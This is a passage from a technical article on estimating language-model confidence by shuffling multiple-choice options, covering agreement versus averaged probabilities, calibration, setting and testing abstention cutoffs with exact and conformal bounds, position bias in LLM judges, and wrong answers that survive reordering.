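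The gap and one of the answers used to decide whether a question flips both come from the original ordering, so part of the relation could be circular. On benchmarks with at least three options, leaving that answer out lowered the median from 0.87 to 0.82, so most of the relation remains.

The gap separated flipping questions from those the model always got right (0.88) much better than from stable-wrong ones (0.70), so the stable-wrong questions tended to have smaller gaps than the stable-correct ones. Agreement can't distinguish these two groups, because the answers are unanimous in both, but the probabilities partly can. This is a reason to expect a score based on probabilities to do better than a count of votes.

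*Bits or permutations?* found the same pattern using a flip rate, the share of pairs of orderings that disagree. For Qwen3-0.6B, the flip rate was 72% among the questions with the smallest average lead and zero among those with the largest. Rounding the weights to 4 bits weakened the relation, with flip rates of 79% and 51% for the two groups. It also changed which questions were unstable. The correlation between a question's instability before and after rounding was only 0.20 for this model and 0.64 for the larger Qwen3-1.7B. Agreement should therefore be measured on the exact copy of the model that gives the answers, since another copy may be unstable on different questions.

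### Separating right answers from wrong ones

A model may be uncertain and still right, so evidence about uncertainty doesn't settle whether agreement can identify errors. An early test came from an exam in biopsychology at the University of Groningen. Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2024), in *Can Model Uncertainty Function as a Proxy for Multiple-Choice Question Item Difficulty?*, wanted to know whether a model's uncertainty predicts how many students get a question wrong. It did so only weakly. But they also asked four models, all now obsolete, each of 451 three-option questions under all six orderings, and counted how often the model chose the same content every time. The last two columns follow from their figures, and all values are in per cent:

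| Model | Accuracy | Unanimous when right | Unanimous when wrong | Unanimous overall | Accuracy when unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-34b | 84.3 | 56.8 | 9.9 | 49.4 | 96.9 |
| Mistral-7b | 73.8 | 63.1 | 22.0 | 52.3 | 89.0 |
| Llama3-8b | 75.8 | 75.1 | 32.1 | 64.7 | 88.0 |
| Llama3-70b | 89.8 | 93.8 | 56.5 | 90.0 | 93.6 |

Yi-34b was the most sensitive to order. Its error rate was 3.1% when it was unanimous, compared with 15.7% overall. Llama3-70b was the least sensitive, and its error rate was 6.4% when it was unanimous, compared with 10.2% overall. It was unanimous on more than half of the questions it got wrong. The handicap argument predicts this contrast, although part of it arises because Yi-34b was unanimous on so few questions. The models differ much less when unanimity is used as a yes-or-no score, with an AUROC of 0.73 for Yi-34b and 0.69 for Llama3-70b.

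For confidence scores, the AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. *Bits or permutations?* calculated it for three scores on 1,200 four-option questions:

| Model and weights | Top probability, one ordering | Agreement, four orderings | Top mean probability, four orderings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, 16 bits | 0.687 | 0.705 | 0.721 |
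| Qwen3-0.6B, 4 bits | 0.560 | 0.650 | 0.658 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 16 bits | 0.777 | 0.795 | 0.796 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 4 bits | 0.750 | 0.782 | 0.782 |

At full precision, agreement beat the single-ordering probability by only 0.018 for each model and took four times as many runs. Its advantage was larger with 4-bit weights, especially for Qwen3-0.6B, whose single-ordering probability had become close to useless as a measure of confidence. The 4-bit model had a severe preference for option A, so much of its apparent confidence reflected the letter rather than the content of the answer.

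The first column measures how well a single ordering's confidence identifies that ordering's own errors, while the other two concern the errors of the combined answer. The mean probability was never worse than agreement in this table, and it comes from the same four runs. If a service returns probabilities, there seems to be no reason to use agreement instead.

Khan and Allan Kevin T offer a cleaner comparison. They used the same two models with 8-bit weights, and had every score predict errors in the same answer, the one from the original ordering. The AUROCs below come from 4,199 questions:

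| Score | Extra runs | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the original probabilities | 0 | 0.682 | 0.767 |
| Whether a second ordering changes the answer | 1 | 0.657 | 0.705 |
| Divergence between the two orderings | 1 | 0.650 | 0.797 |
| Second ordering's probability for the first answer | 1 | 0.732 | 0.809 |
| The same comparison with the second ordering, combined with the original confidence | 1 | 0.742 | 0.815 |

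Agreement between two orderings did worse than the entropy, which requires no second run. The second run became clearly useful once the score used the probability, not just whether the answer changed. This graded score correlated only moderately with the original entropy (0.47), so it added information that the first run lacked.

For Qwen3-0.6B, the share of three further rotations that disagreed with the original answer gave 0.735 on the full set of 8,398 questions, while the graded score from one extra run gave 0.737. One extra run was therefore as informative as three votes for a user with access to probabilities, but a user who gets only letters needs the extra votes.

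The graded score still produces errors in both directions. When asked for a characteristic of a developed country, Qwen3-0.6B gave a wrong option a probability of 0.972, which fell to 0.294 when the options moved by one place. On a school science question about pouring milk over dry cereal, the probability of its correct answer fell from 0.829 to 0.295, so the second ordering gave almost as much reason to doubt this right answer as the wrong one.

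### How averaging changes calibration

A confidence score can rank answers well and still differ from the model's actual accuracy. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) measures this difference. To calculate it, researchers group answers by confidence, take the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the differences, weighting each group by its size. If a model has a confidence of 0.8 on 100 answers and gets 70 right, the difference for that group is 0.1.

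*Bits or permutations?* compared the top probability from one ordering with the top mean probability over four:

| Model and weights | Confidence, one ordering | Accuracy, one ordering | ECE, one ordering | Confidence, four orderings | Accuracy, four orderings | ECE, four orderings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, 16 bits | 0.676 | 0.494 | 0.182 | 0.579 | 0.547 | 0.032 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 4 bits | 0.683 | 0.351 | 0.332 | 0.391 | 0.477 | 0.087 |
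| Qwen3-1.7B, 16 bits | 0.914 | 0.674 | 0.240 | 0.797 | 0.713 | 0.084 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 4 bits | 0.902 | 0.618 | 0.284 | 0.748 | 0.667 | 0.086 |

The improvement is large. For the first model, about two thirds of it comes from lower confidence and the rest from higher accuracy. Averaging over the orderings either lowers confidence or leaves it at the average for single orderings, because an option's mean probability can never exceed the average of the winning probabilities. In the invented question, the winning probabilities of the four orderings are 0.536, 0.381, 0.455 and 0.690, which average 0.515. The top mean probability is only 0.385, because different options won in different orderings.

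This helps models that start out overconfident, as these two did, but would make an underconfident model worse. It overcorrected the 4-bit copy of Qwen3-0.6B in the second row, which ended with an average confidence of 0.391 and an accuracy of 0.477. These results are for the top mean probability. The study didn't test whether an agreement of 0.75 corresponds to 75% accuracy, and the derivation gives no reason to expect that it would.

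Overconfidence can also be corrected without extra runs. Khan and Allan Kevin T used questions with known answers to fit a formula that converts three measures of confidence from a single ordering into a probability of being right. The formula lowered the ECE of Qwen3-0.6B from 0.181 to 0.014 and that of Qwen3-1.7B from 0.212 to 0.021. They had 4,199 answered questions to fit it on and didn't try fewer. Averaging over orderings needs no known answers, which is its main advantage here.

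The second ordering did improve the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong). It fell from 0.221 to 0.204 for the smaller model and from 0.178 to 0.160 for the larger. A lower Brier score can come from better calibration or from better separation of right and wrong answers. Calibration was already good in both cases, so the gain came from separation. Someone with enough answered questions can therefore fix calibration first and use extra orderings to rank answers better.

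### Reordering compared with resampling

Resampling with a single ordering also yields an agreement score, but its meaning depends on how the model answers. If the model writes only a letter, the score approaches that letter's probability under that ordering, which still reflects the model's preference for certain letters. A service that returns probabilities gives the same number in a single run.

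Resampling adds more information when the model reasons before answering. Each sample then contains a new chain of reasoning, and one run can't show how often such chains would lead to the same answer.

The software can also draw each answer at random while shuffling the order. The share of draws that pick an option then approaches that option's mean probability over the orderings, which is 0.385 for W. This also works for a model with no letter preference. Its option with a support of 0.26 won 100% of the orderings when the software always took the most probable letter, but would win only about 26% of random draws. A developer can therefore get a useful score from such a model even if the service hides the probabilities.

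With commercial models it is often hard to know which of the two effects an agreement score reflects. Ok and colleagues asked three of them 535 MMLU questions under four rotations, and asked the first ordering a second time:

| Model | Changed on any of four rotations | Changed when the same ordering was repeated | Changed between two orderings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.6% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
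| GPT-5.6 Terra | 11.6% | 6.2% | 6.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 34.2% | 16.8% | 21.0% |

Only GPT-6 Luna changed its answer clearly more often when the order changed than when it stayed the same. For the other two models, most of the apparent sensitivity to order could be ordinary randomness. Small models also vary when nothing changes. In *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026) asked small models identical multiple-choice questions ten times each, and the models typically answered only 50% to 85% of the questions the same way every time.

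Randomness can also hide an effect of order. *Same Evidence, Different Answer* (2026) measured how much more often answers differ between orderings than between repeated runs of the same ordering. For Gemini Flash and Gemini Pro, this excess was about 0.05 at a temperature of zero (temperature controls the randomness of decoding). At higher temperatures, it averaged 0.022 for Flash and 0.017 for Pro.

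To separate the two sources, one needs several samples under each ordering. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* took five samples under each of four rotations to see how much a model's stated confidence depended on order. The same design works for votes. For each ordering, take the share of samples that chose the permutation vote. With m samples per ordering,

variance due to order ≈ variance between the orderings' shares − average variance within an ordering ÷ m

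Suppose the winning content gets 5, 5, 5 and 0 of the five samples under the four orderings. There is no variance within any ordering, so the disagreement is entirely due to order. If it gets 4, 4, 3 and 4, the shares differ by less than we would expect from random sampling alone, so the estimated effect of order is zero. Overall agreement is 15 out of 20 in both cases. More samples would help settle the second case, but in the first they would only repeat what the orderings have already shown. This method requires 20 runs per question, so it is better suited to studying a model than to routine checks.

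Resampling has AUROCs in roughly the same range as the 0.705 and 0.795 for reordering in *Bits or permutations?*, but the figures cannot be compared directly because the models, the questions and the ways of answering all differ. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026), agreement between samples on psychology questions had an average AUROC of 0.633 with two samples, 0.700 with five and 0.725 with eight. Asking the model once how confident it was gave 0.681. Combining stated confidence with agreement over only two samples gave 0.755, better than agreement over eight. Arana and colleagues found 0.656 for the entropy of five samples on multiple-choice questions, but they used only 50 questions with each of four models.

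*From Discovery to Decision* (Li and Li, 2026) is the closest thing to a direct comparison, though it used a word-sorting task instead of multiple-choice questions. Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, answered each problem repeatedly, with the input either unchanged or rearranged between calls. Rearranging the input raised the accuracy of the plurality vote by 21.1 points, although single answers were right about as often either way. Li and Li attribute the gain to a change in how often the same wrong answers recur.

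Li and Li prove that spreading wrong answers over more options can only help a plurality vote, if the share of right answers stays the same. In one calculation, a model is right 30% of the time, gives no answer 10% of the time and gives the same wrong answer the other 60% of the time. A vote over 16 calls is right 7.4% of the time. If the wrong answers are instead spread evenly over 32 options, the vote is right 88.7% of the time. A four-option question has only three wrong answers, so reordering its options should help much less than rearranging a sorting problem.

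Spreading the wrong votes over more answers lowers the agreement behind a wrong winner, even when the winner stays the same. If right answers keep their agreement, the score should separate right answers from wrong ones better. This is a conjecture, because Li and Li measured which answer won, not how well agreement identified errors. Khan and Allan Kevin T meant to include sampled reasoning in their comparison but ran out of computing budget. None of these studies compares the AUROCs of the two kinds of agreement at equal compute. A fair comparison would use the same questions, number of calls and temperature for both, and would spread the resampled votes over several starting orders so that one lucky order doesn't decide the result.

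## Setting and testing a rule for abstaining

A confidence score ranks answers, but someone still has to choose the cutoff below which the system withholds them. Medical benchmarks from 2026 suggest that the simplest approach, telling the model to abstain when it is unsure, does not work because models abstain too rarely. They also suggest that changes to the prompt have large and uneven effects on how often models abstain.

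### Leaving the decision to the model

Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, took 990 questions from two sets of medical exam questions and removed the correct option from half of them. They told five models to choose the best answer, or to abstain if no option was appropriate. They then repeated the test with a prompt that encouraged abstention under uncertainty. The table gives the share of unanswerable MedQA questions that each model answered anyway:

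| Model | Ordinary prompt | Safety prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 64% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% | 65% |
| Grok 3 | 75% | 29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% | 48% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78% | 53% |

The results on the other set were similar. The safety prompt reduced most models' accuracy on the intact questions only slightly, with an average loss of one point, but Grok 3 lost more. The same prompt changed Grok 3's results by 46 points and Gemini's by 7, so a developer can't get a particular error rate by adjusting the wording.

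*LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a similar benchmark, MedQAbstain, with an explicit "I abstain" option. Models rarely chose it, even when they couldn't see the question.

Both tests remove the correct option, whereas a voting system usually faces questions where the right answer is listed and the model picks another. The MedAbstain benchmark, from *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to this situation. It keeps the original options, deletes the most informative fact from each question and adds an option to abstain. Human annotators thought abstaining was right for 38 of 49 such questions. Models from the Qwen family abstained on only 5 of those 38, and on 2 of the other 11.

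Qwen2.5-7B had the opposite problem. When asked to reason first, it abstained on 60% of the complete MedQA questions and 71% of those with a missing fact, so the missing fact made little difference. Adding four worked examples to the prompt cut abstention on the complete questions to 17%. The four GPT models in the study never abstained under any condition. That is a little suspicious, since one of them was close to guessing in some conditions, and it may partly reflect the study's method of reading the answers.

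Setting the rule outside the model avoids these problems. A person chooses a cutoff based on measured error rates, and the software withholds an answer if agreement across answer orders is below that cutoff.

### From labelled questions to a cutoff

Setting the rule takes some questions with known answers and a decision about how many errors are acceptable:

1. Collect labelled questions that resemble the ones the system will face, ideally a random sample of real ones.
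2. Choose the highest error rate you would tolerate among the answers the system gives, before seeing any results.
3. Ask every question under the full set of orderings, and count right and wrong votes at each level of agreement.
4. For each possible cutoff, calculate how high the true error rate could plausibly be.
5. Fix the most permissive cutoff that meets the target, and record the model version, prompt and orderings with it.
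6. Test the rule once on fresh questions.
7. Keep checking a sample of its answers after the system goes into use.

In the first step, a public benchmark is a poor substitute for real questions because it may be easier or harder than the real task, and the model may have seen its questions in training.

Suppose 500 labelled questions, each asked under four orderings, give these invented results:

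| Orderings that agree | Questions | Correct | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 300 | 276 | 24 | 8.0% |
| Three | 120 | 78 | 42 | 35.0% |
| Two or fewer | 80 | 32 | 48 | 60.0% |

Answering all 500 would give an accuracy of 77.2%. *Coverage* is the share of questions that the system answers, and *retained accuracy* is its accuracy on those. The three possible rules compare as follows:

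| Answer when | Coverage | Retained accuracy | Error rate | Upper bound on error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four agree | 60% | 92.0% | 8.0% | 11.1% |
| At least three agree | 84% | 84.3% | 15.7% | 18.9% |
| Always | 100% | 77.2% | 22.8% | 26.1% |

The second rule's error rate of 15.7% is an average over two groups of questions with very different error rates. The 120 questions that it adds have an error rate of 35%, and whether to answer them depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than passing the question to a person. If a wrong answer is as bad as k referrals, and the person is always right, then answering a group of questions is better than referring them when the group's error rate times k is below one. This means k must be below 12.5 for the unanimous questions and below about 2.9 for the questions on which three orderings agree.

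### How far to trust the measured error

The last column of the table shows the one-sided 95% exact (Clopper–Pearson) bound. This is the true error rate at which a sample would have only a 5% chance of containing so few errors. If the true error rate on unanimous questions were 11.1%, a sample of 300 would contain 24 or fewer errors about one time in twenty. A spreadsheet can calculate the bound as the 95th percentile of a beta distribution whose parameters are the number of wrong answers plus one (25) and the number of right answers (276).

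With a tolerated error rate of 10%, the unanimous rule fails because its bound is above 10%, even though its measured error rate is 8.0%. It would have passed with 21 or fewer errors in 300. Collecting more labelled questions could also lower the bound. If the measured rate stayed at 8%, the bound would fall to 10% with about 640 unanimous questions, which would take nearly 1,100 labelled questions in all.

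The bound applies to a single rule chosen in advance. If a developer checks ten rules and keeps any that passes, the chance of approving a bad one by luck is higher than 5%. Fixed-sequence testing avoids this. The developer starts with the strictest rule, moves to the next one only if it passes, and stops at the first failure. A rule that exceeds the target can be approved only if the first such rule in the sequence passes, and the chance of that is at most 5%. With a target of 12%, the unanimous rule passes at 11.1%, and testing stops at the next rule, which fails at 18.9%.

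Developers often use the same data to make other choices, such as which prompt or set of orderings to use, and the bound doesn't account for those choices. The test on fresh questions does. If developers change the rule after that test, for example because it failed, they need new questions to test it again.

The fresh test should also include a baseline that asks each question once and answers the 60% with the highest single-ordering probability. If its error rate is also about 8%, the three extra runs per question don't improve the decision to abstain, though they may still improve the answers. Earlier sections showed that the single-ordering probability is sometimes nearly as good at identifying errors.

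### Cutoffs between the levels

Four orderings allow only four levels of agreement: 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. In the example, coverage jumps from 60% to 84% with nothing in between, and the error rate nearly doubles. A developer with a target error rate of 10% might be able to accept a few answers beyond the unanimous ones, but can't use agreement to choose them.

The top mean probability can separate questions within a level. Suppose it divides the 120 questions on which three orderings agree into three equal groups:

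| Questions added, most confident first | Correct in the group | Total coverage | Error rate of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 60% | 8.0% |
| First 40 | 35 | 68% | 8.5% |
| Next 40 | 26 | 76% | 11.3% |
| Last 40 | 17 | 84% | 15.7% |

Adding the first group raises coverage by eight points and the error rate by only half a point. The same method could also remove the least confident of the unanimous answers. Using the mean probability as the only score would be simpler, and *Bits or permutations?* found it at least as good as agreement at separating right answers from wrong ones. But a continuous score allows hundreds of cutoffs, which makes fixed-sequence testing or a fresh test more important.

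If the service returns only answer letters, more orderings would give more levels of agreement. Eight orderings give up to eight levels, but each question then costs twice as much as with four.

### Conformal risk control

*Conformal* methods use labelled examples to set a cutoff that comes with a guarantee about the next case. They assume nothing about how good the model is or how its scores are distributed, but they do require the labelled and future questions to be *exchangeable*, which roughly means that the questions come from the same source, so their order carries no information.

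Conformal risk control, in its standard form, limits the expected loss on the next case. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) applies it to models that judge which of two responses is better. The loss is 1 if the model commits to a response and the human label disagrees, and 0 otherwise, so an abstention counts as no error. For a loss of this kind, the method chooses the most permissive rule that satisfies

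(wrong answers given + 1) ÷ (labelled questions + 1) ≤ target

The formula adds one to both the numerator and the denominator to allow for the next question, which it counts as wrong. In the example, the unanimous rule gives 25 ÷ 501, or just under 5.0%, and the rule that also accepts agreement in three out of four orders gives 67 ÷ 501, or 13.4%. A target of 5% would therefore narrowly allow the unanimous rule.

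That 5% is a share of all questions, including those the system doesn't answer. The error rate among the answers it gives is still 8%. The gap widens as coverage falls, so at 20% coverage a quarter of the answers could be wrong and the system would still meet the target. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) reports results for a clinical system that could only decide or abstain. It decided in 137 of 200 cases and was wrong in 32, which is 16.0% of all cases but 23.4% of its decisions. Someone who relies on the answers probably cares more about the second percentage. The system also decided in 93 of the 150 cases with incomplete evidence.

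Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, aim at that second percentage directly. For a target α, each wrong answer given adds 1 − α to a running total, and each right one subtracts α. The rule must bring the total over the labelled questions to −1 or lower. With a target of 10%, the unanimous rule passes easily:

24 × 0.9 − 276 × 0.1 = −6

Adding the questions with three agreeing orderings brings the total to +24, so that rule fails.

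The unanimous rule thus meets a 10% target by the conformal method, although its exact bound is 11.1%. The exact bound limits the chance that an unlucky set of labelled questions leads to a rule that exceeds the target. The conformal guarantee holds on average over all the sets that could have been drawn, so some sets may still produce rules that exceed the target. Badshah and colleagues regard exact bounds as conservative because they make the system withhold more answers. But a developer who sets a rule once has only one set of labelled questions, so the exact bound seems preferable when errors have serious consequences.

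The SCOPE guarantee is also weaker than its theorem implies. The theorem covers any model, however poor, but a simple case contradicts it. Suppose the confidence score is useless, and 20% of answers are wrong at every confidence level. No cutoff can achieve an error rate of 10%, so the only safe choice is never to answer. Yet there is about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) that the ten most confident labelled answers are all correct. The total then reaches −1, and the method starts giving answers, 20% of which are wrong. The standard version avoids this problem because a stricter rule can never increase the number of wrong answers given, though it can increase the error rate among the answers that remain.

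This flaw matters much less when the score is informative and there are many labelled examples. Badshah and colleagues tested their method on human preferences between pairs of responses, using 2,000 pairs from each benchmark. They set the cutoff on half of the pairs and tested it on the other half, repeating this with 1,000 random splits. With a target error rate of 10%, the average error rate was between 9.7% and 9.9%.

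Another conformal method returns a set of options instead of a single answer. Machcha and colleagues used 30% of their questions to find a probability cutoff, chosen so that the options above it should include the right one 90% of the time. A set with one option indicates confidence, and a larger set could be a reason to abstain. *Do Large Language Models Know When Not to Answer in Medical QA?* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2025), an earlier workshop paper, recommends one version of set size for that purpose. For GPT-4.1 without reasoning, which got 82% of MedQA questions right, the sets averaged 1.9 options.

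The 90% guarantee covers all questions together, so accuracy on the one-option sets can be lower. If half of the sets have one option and all the misses fall among them, 20% of the answers given are wrong. A developer whose model abstains on larger sets therefore still has to measure the error rate of the remaining answers.

### When the questions change

Every method so far relies on future questions resembling the labelled ones. If a system tuned on general medical questions starts to receive mostly cardiology questions, neither the exact bound nor the conformal guarantee applies.

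Even without such a change, the error rate is only an average. Of the 300 unanimous questions in the example, 250 might be general questions with 12 errors (4.8%) and 50 might be cardiology questions with another 12 (24%). A user who asks only about cardiology would then get wrong answers three times as often as the overall 8% suggests. Where such groups matter, each needs its own table, though with only 50 questions the bound for cardiology would be very loose.

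The share of unanimous answers is easy to monitor because it requires no labels. If it falls from 60% to 45%, either the questions or the model has changed. But a stable share is only weak evidence that accuracy has held, since a new topic can produce answers that are unanimous and wrong. The people who handle withheld questions create labels for them as they work, but measuring the error rate among the answers the system gives requires labeling a separate random sample of those answers.

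Such a sample can be fairly small if the aim is to catch large changes. If nothing had changed, 100 answered questions would contain about 8 errors on average, with only about a 3% chance of 14 or more. A count that high would therefore be a good reason to suspend the rule and collect new labels. Weekly checks would still produce a false alarm every eight months or so on average.

A new version of the model also requires a new table, even if the questions stay the same. *Bits or permutations?* found that rounding a model's weights alone changed which questions were unstable. Commercial services sometimes update a model without changing its name, so it helps to rerun a fixed set of questions regularly.

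### A rule that needs no labels

Labelled questions are expensive, so an unsupervised rule, which needs no labels, is attractive. *A novel method for analyzing output variations from large language model* (2026) derives one from a Gaussian mixture, a statistical model that describes data as overlapping bell-shaped clusters and gives the probability that a point belongs to each.

For multiple-choice questions, the method works roughly as follows:

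1. Ask each question under all cyclic orderings and record the model's score for every option.
2. Fit one mixture to the scores, without using the correct answers. The same mixture serves every option of every question.
3. For each option, calculate the probability that a majority of the orderings would select it, and use these probabilities to choose the answer.
4. Calculate an inconsistency score for each option as well, and abstain if the highest one reaches a threshold.

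The mixture can come from different questions than those it is applied to. One test used a mixture from MMLU on MedQA, MedMCQA and ARC.

The study used three models (Llama-2, Llama-3 and GLM-4) and 13 datasets. Eight of these were classification tasks, where every item has the same options, and five were sets of multiple-choice questions. It tested abstention only on the multiple-choice questions. The accompanying software compares seven rules:

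| The rule abstains when | Source of the threshold |
|---|---|
| The mixture's inconsistency score is high | The mixture, without labels |
| The top probability under one ordering is low | Labelled questions |
| The top mean probability over the orderings is low | Labelled questions |
| The entropy under one ordering is high | Labelled questions |
| The orderings' probabilities diverge from each other | Labelled questions |
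| The orderings are not unanimous | Fixed |
| The variance across orderings is high | Labelled questions |

On the medical questions, the mixture was better at abstention than the existing methods it was compared with, but only about as good as other methods at choosing answers. The models are old (Llama-2 dates from 2023), so the advantage may not carry over to models that are less affected by answer order.

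The study has two measures of success. One is retained accuracy. The other is the F1 score of the decision to abstain, which is

2 × wrong answers withheld ÷ (all answers withheld + all wrong answers)

In the invented table, the unanimous rule withholds 200 answers, including 90 of the 114 wrong ones. Its F1 score is 180 ÷ 314, or 0.57. The rule that also accepts three-out-of-four agreement has an F1 of 96 ÷ 194, or 0.49. The stricter rule scores higher, but F1 gives equal weight to withholding a right answer and letting a wrong one through, and in medicine those two errors are rarely equally harmful. Retained accuracy can mislead too, because a rule can raise it by answering only the easiest questions. Both F1 and retained accuracy are of little use without the coverage.

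The study also scores each rule by whether the answer under a *single* ordering is right, then averages the results over the orderings. For the unanimous rule, this does not affect retained accuracy, because the model gives the same answer under every ordering on the questions the rule retains. The rule's F1 score does depend on the ordering, because the model's answers vary on the questions it withholds. For the other rules, the permutation vote might be more accurate than the single answers, so the comparison could understate how well they would work in a voting system.

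A threshold set without labels is also not tied to a tolerated error rate. The mixture can identify the questions on which the orderings conflict most, but someone has to check the remaining answers to find out how many are wrong. In practice, the mixture is probably useful as one more score for ranking questions, with the cutoff still set using labelled examples.

### When a model judges two answers

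Developers often use a language model as a judge to compare two responses, for example to rank chatbots or produce training data. The judge may be biased towards whichever response comes first. Two responses have only two possible orders, so trying both takes just two calls. Agreement is 1 if the judge picks the same response in both orders; otherwise it is 0.5 and the vote is tied.

One remedy is to accept a verdict only if both orders produce it. *Rehearse* (2026) calls this strict consensus and uses it in automated research, where a judge predicts which proposed modifications will work before anyone runs them. Averaged over three judge models, 79.5% of accepted verdicts were right when the judge saw only the reasons for each proposal, and 84.2% were right with the full method, which also draws on the history of earlier attempts. Such a comparison is fair only if coverage is similar, because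 a judge that abstains more often can get a higher percentage right without being better at judging.

Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, a study of training models to ignore order, use a stricter score. A pair counts as correct only if the judge chooses the right response in both orders, so a disagreement counts as a failure. When every pair has a right answer, simple formulas connect the different scores:

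- strict score = coverage × retained accuracy
- average accuracy over both orders = strict score + half the share of disagreements

The second formula holds because exactly one of two conflicting verdicts must be right. If a judge agrees with itself on 80% of pairs and is right on 85% of those, its strict score is 68% and its average accuracy is 78%. The formulas also work in reverse, so a reader can calculate from those two scores that the orders disagreed on 20% of pairs, even if a paper doesn't report it.

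Strict consensus ignores how close each verdict was. Badshah and colleagues instead average the judge's probability for a response over both orders and abstain if the mean is too close to 0.5. They convert the mean into an entropy first, but with two options this doesn't change the ranking. Four invented pairs show how the approaches differ:

| Probability for response X when first | Probability for X when second | Strict consensus | Mean |
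|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.85 | X | 0.90 |
| 0.55 | 0.52 | X | 0.535 |
| 0.95 | 0.15 | abstain | 0.55 |
| 0.98 | 0.45 | abstain | 0.715 |

Strict consensus accepts the second pair, where the judge barely favors one response, and rejects the fourth, where it favors one fairly clearly. Averaging ranks the fourth pair well above the second. On every combination of model and benchmark tested, averaging also separated right verdicts from wrong ones better than agreement did, which matches the results for longer lists of options. Averaging requires access to the judge's probabilities. The data excluded pairs that people had rated as ties, so it is unclear how averaging would treat equally good responses.

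The guarantees are harder to prove for more than two responses. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) handles this case with a conformal step that narrows the list of candidates, followed by a second step that picks a winner or abstains.

If the judge's two verdicts conflict, a developer can record a tie or an abstention, and the choice can change the result. Suppose chatbot X beats chatbot Y in both orders on 45 of 100 prompts, Y beats X in both orders on 25, and the verdict changes with the order on the other 30. If the 30 count as ties, worth half a win each, X's win rate is 60%. If they are dropped, it is 45 out of 70, or 64%. Recording a tie implies that the two responses are about equally good. That is reasonable when both verdicts were narrow, but less so when the judge strongly prefers whichever response comes first, because the conflict then reveals little about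 the responses. Abstaining avoids that implication, but it bases the win rate only on the clearer cases, which exaggerates the difference between the chatbots if the remaining prompts are closer contests. Sending the 30 pairs to human judges avoids both problems but requires 30 human judgments.

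## Wrong answers that every ordering repeats

Shuffling the answer options changes their letters and positions but not their content. It can therefore expose an error when a model picks a wrong option because of its letter or position. If the model picks the option because of its content, it will probably pick it again under every ordering. More orderings can't correct such an answer, and the agreement between them makes it look trustworthy.

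The limit holds even if the product formula is exactly right. If a wrong option has a support of 0.60 and the right one 0.25, the geometric mean over all rotations removes every effect of order and returns 0.60 and 0.25, so the wrong option still ranks above the right one.

Stable-wrong questions also limit how much abstention can reduce errors. In the previous section's invented example, 24 of the 300 unanimous answers were wrong. Requiring unanimity is the strictest possible cutoff, so no cutoff on agreement could bring the error rate among the answers given below 8%.

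Trying more orderings can lower that limit a little. Ok and colleagues ran eight models under all 24 orderings of four-option questions. The average flip rate was 37.7% over the four rotations and 47.2% over all 24, so some answers that stayed the same across the rotations changed under other orderings. But a model can still give the same wrong answer under all 24.

### Causes of a repeated error

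| Cause | Example | Effect of shuffling | What might expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | The model takes Sydney for the capital of Australia | Same content every time | A reliable outside source |
| Misread question | The model overlooks "not" in "Which of these is not a mammal?" | Same content every time | Rewording the question |
| Wrong answer key | The model is right, but the key lists another option | Same content every time | An expert who checks the key |
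| Memorised answer text | The model learned the listed answer from a copy of the test | Same content every time | Changing the question so that another option is right |
| Memorised letter | The model learned that the answer to this question is C | Same letter, different content | Shuffling |

A misreading can repeat exactly, because the model processes a question that comes before the options identically under every ordering.

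Memorised answers are usually right on the test they come from, so they raise both accuracy and agreement on that test. But the model may also give a memorised answer to a slightly different question from a user, where it can be wrong. A developer who set an abstention cutoff using the public test would therefore expect too few errors. A memorised letter is easier to detect because it refers to a different option after a shuffle.

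Errors in the answer key have the opposite effect, because they count correct answers as errors. If 6 of the 24 unanimous errors in the example came from a faulty key, the true error rate would be 6%, not 8%. Checking 24 questions by hand takes little time, but checking only the apparent errors biases the result, because a faulty key can also mark a wrong answer as correct. A fair check would include a random sample of the answers that the key marks as correct.

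A preference for some superficial cue, such as the longest option, also survives shuffling, because an option keeps its length wherever it stands.

### Repeated errors on hard questions

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate computer science course collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. The participants asked each question 50 times with random decoding. One of the two tests was GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions with four options. In 77% of GPT-4.1's results on GPQA, at least 80% of the samples agreed, and 48% of those majority answers were wrong. On 28% of the questions, every participant who tested GPT-4.1 got a wrong answer with at least 80% agreement, even though the participants had written their own prompts.

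Resampling can't show whether such an error comes from an option's content or from its place in the list. Ding therefore shuffled the options twice for 48 of the questions. GPT-4.1's majority answer had the same content in the original and both shuffled orders on 56% of these questions, and GPT-4.1 mini's did on 35%. Much of the agreement between samples was an effect of the order.

GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29% after the shuffle, close to blind guessing. A general preference for certain letters wouldn't explain the drop, because the correct answers were evenly spread over the letters before the shuffle. The drop may be due to chance, since there were only 48 questions. A model that had partly memorised the original arrangement would also do worse after a shuffle, but the study didn't test for that.

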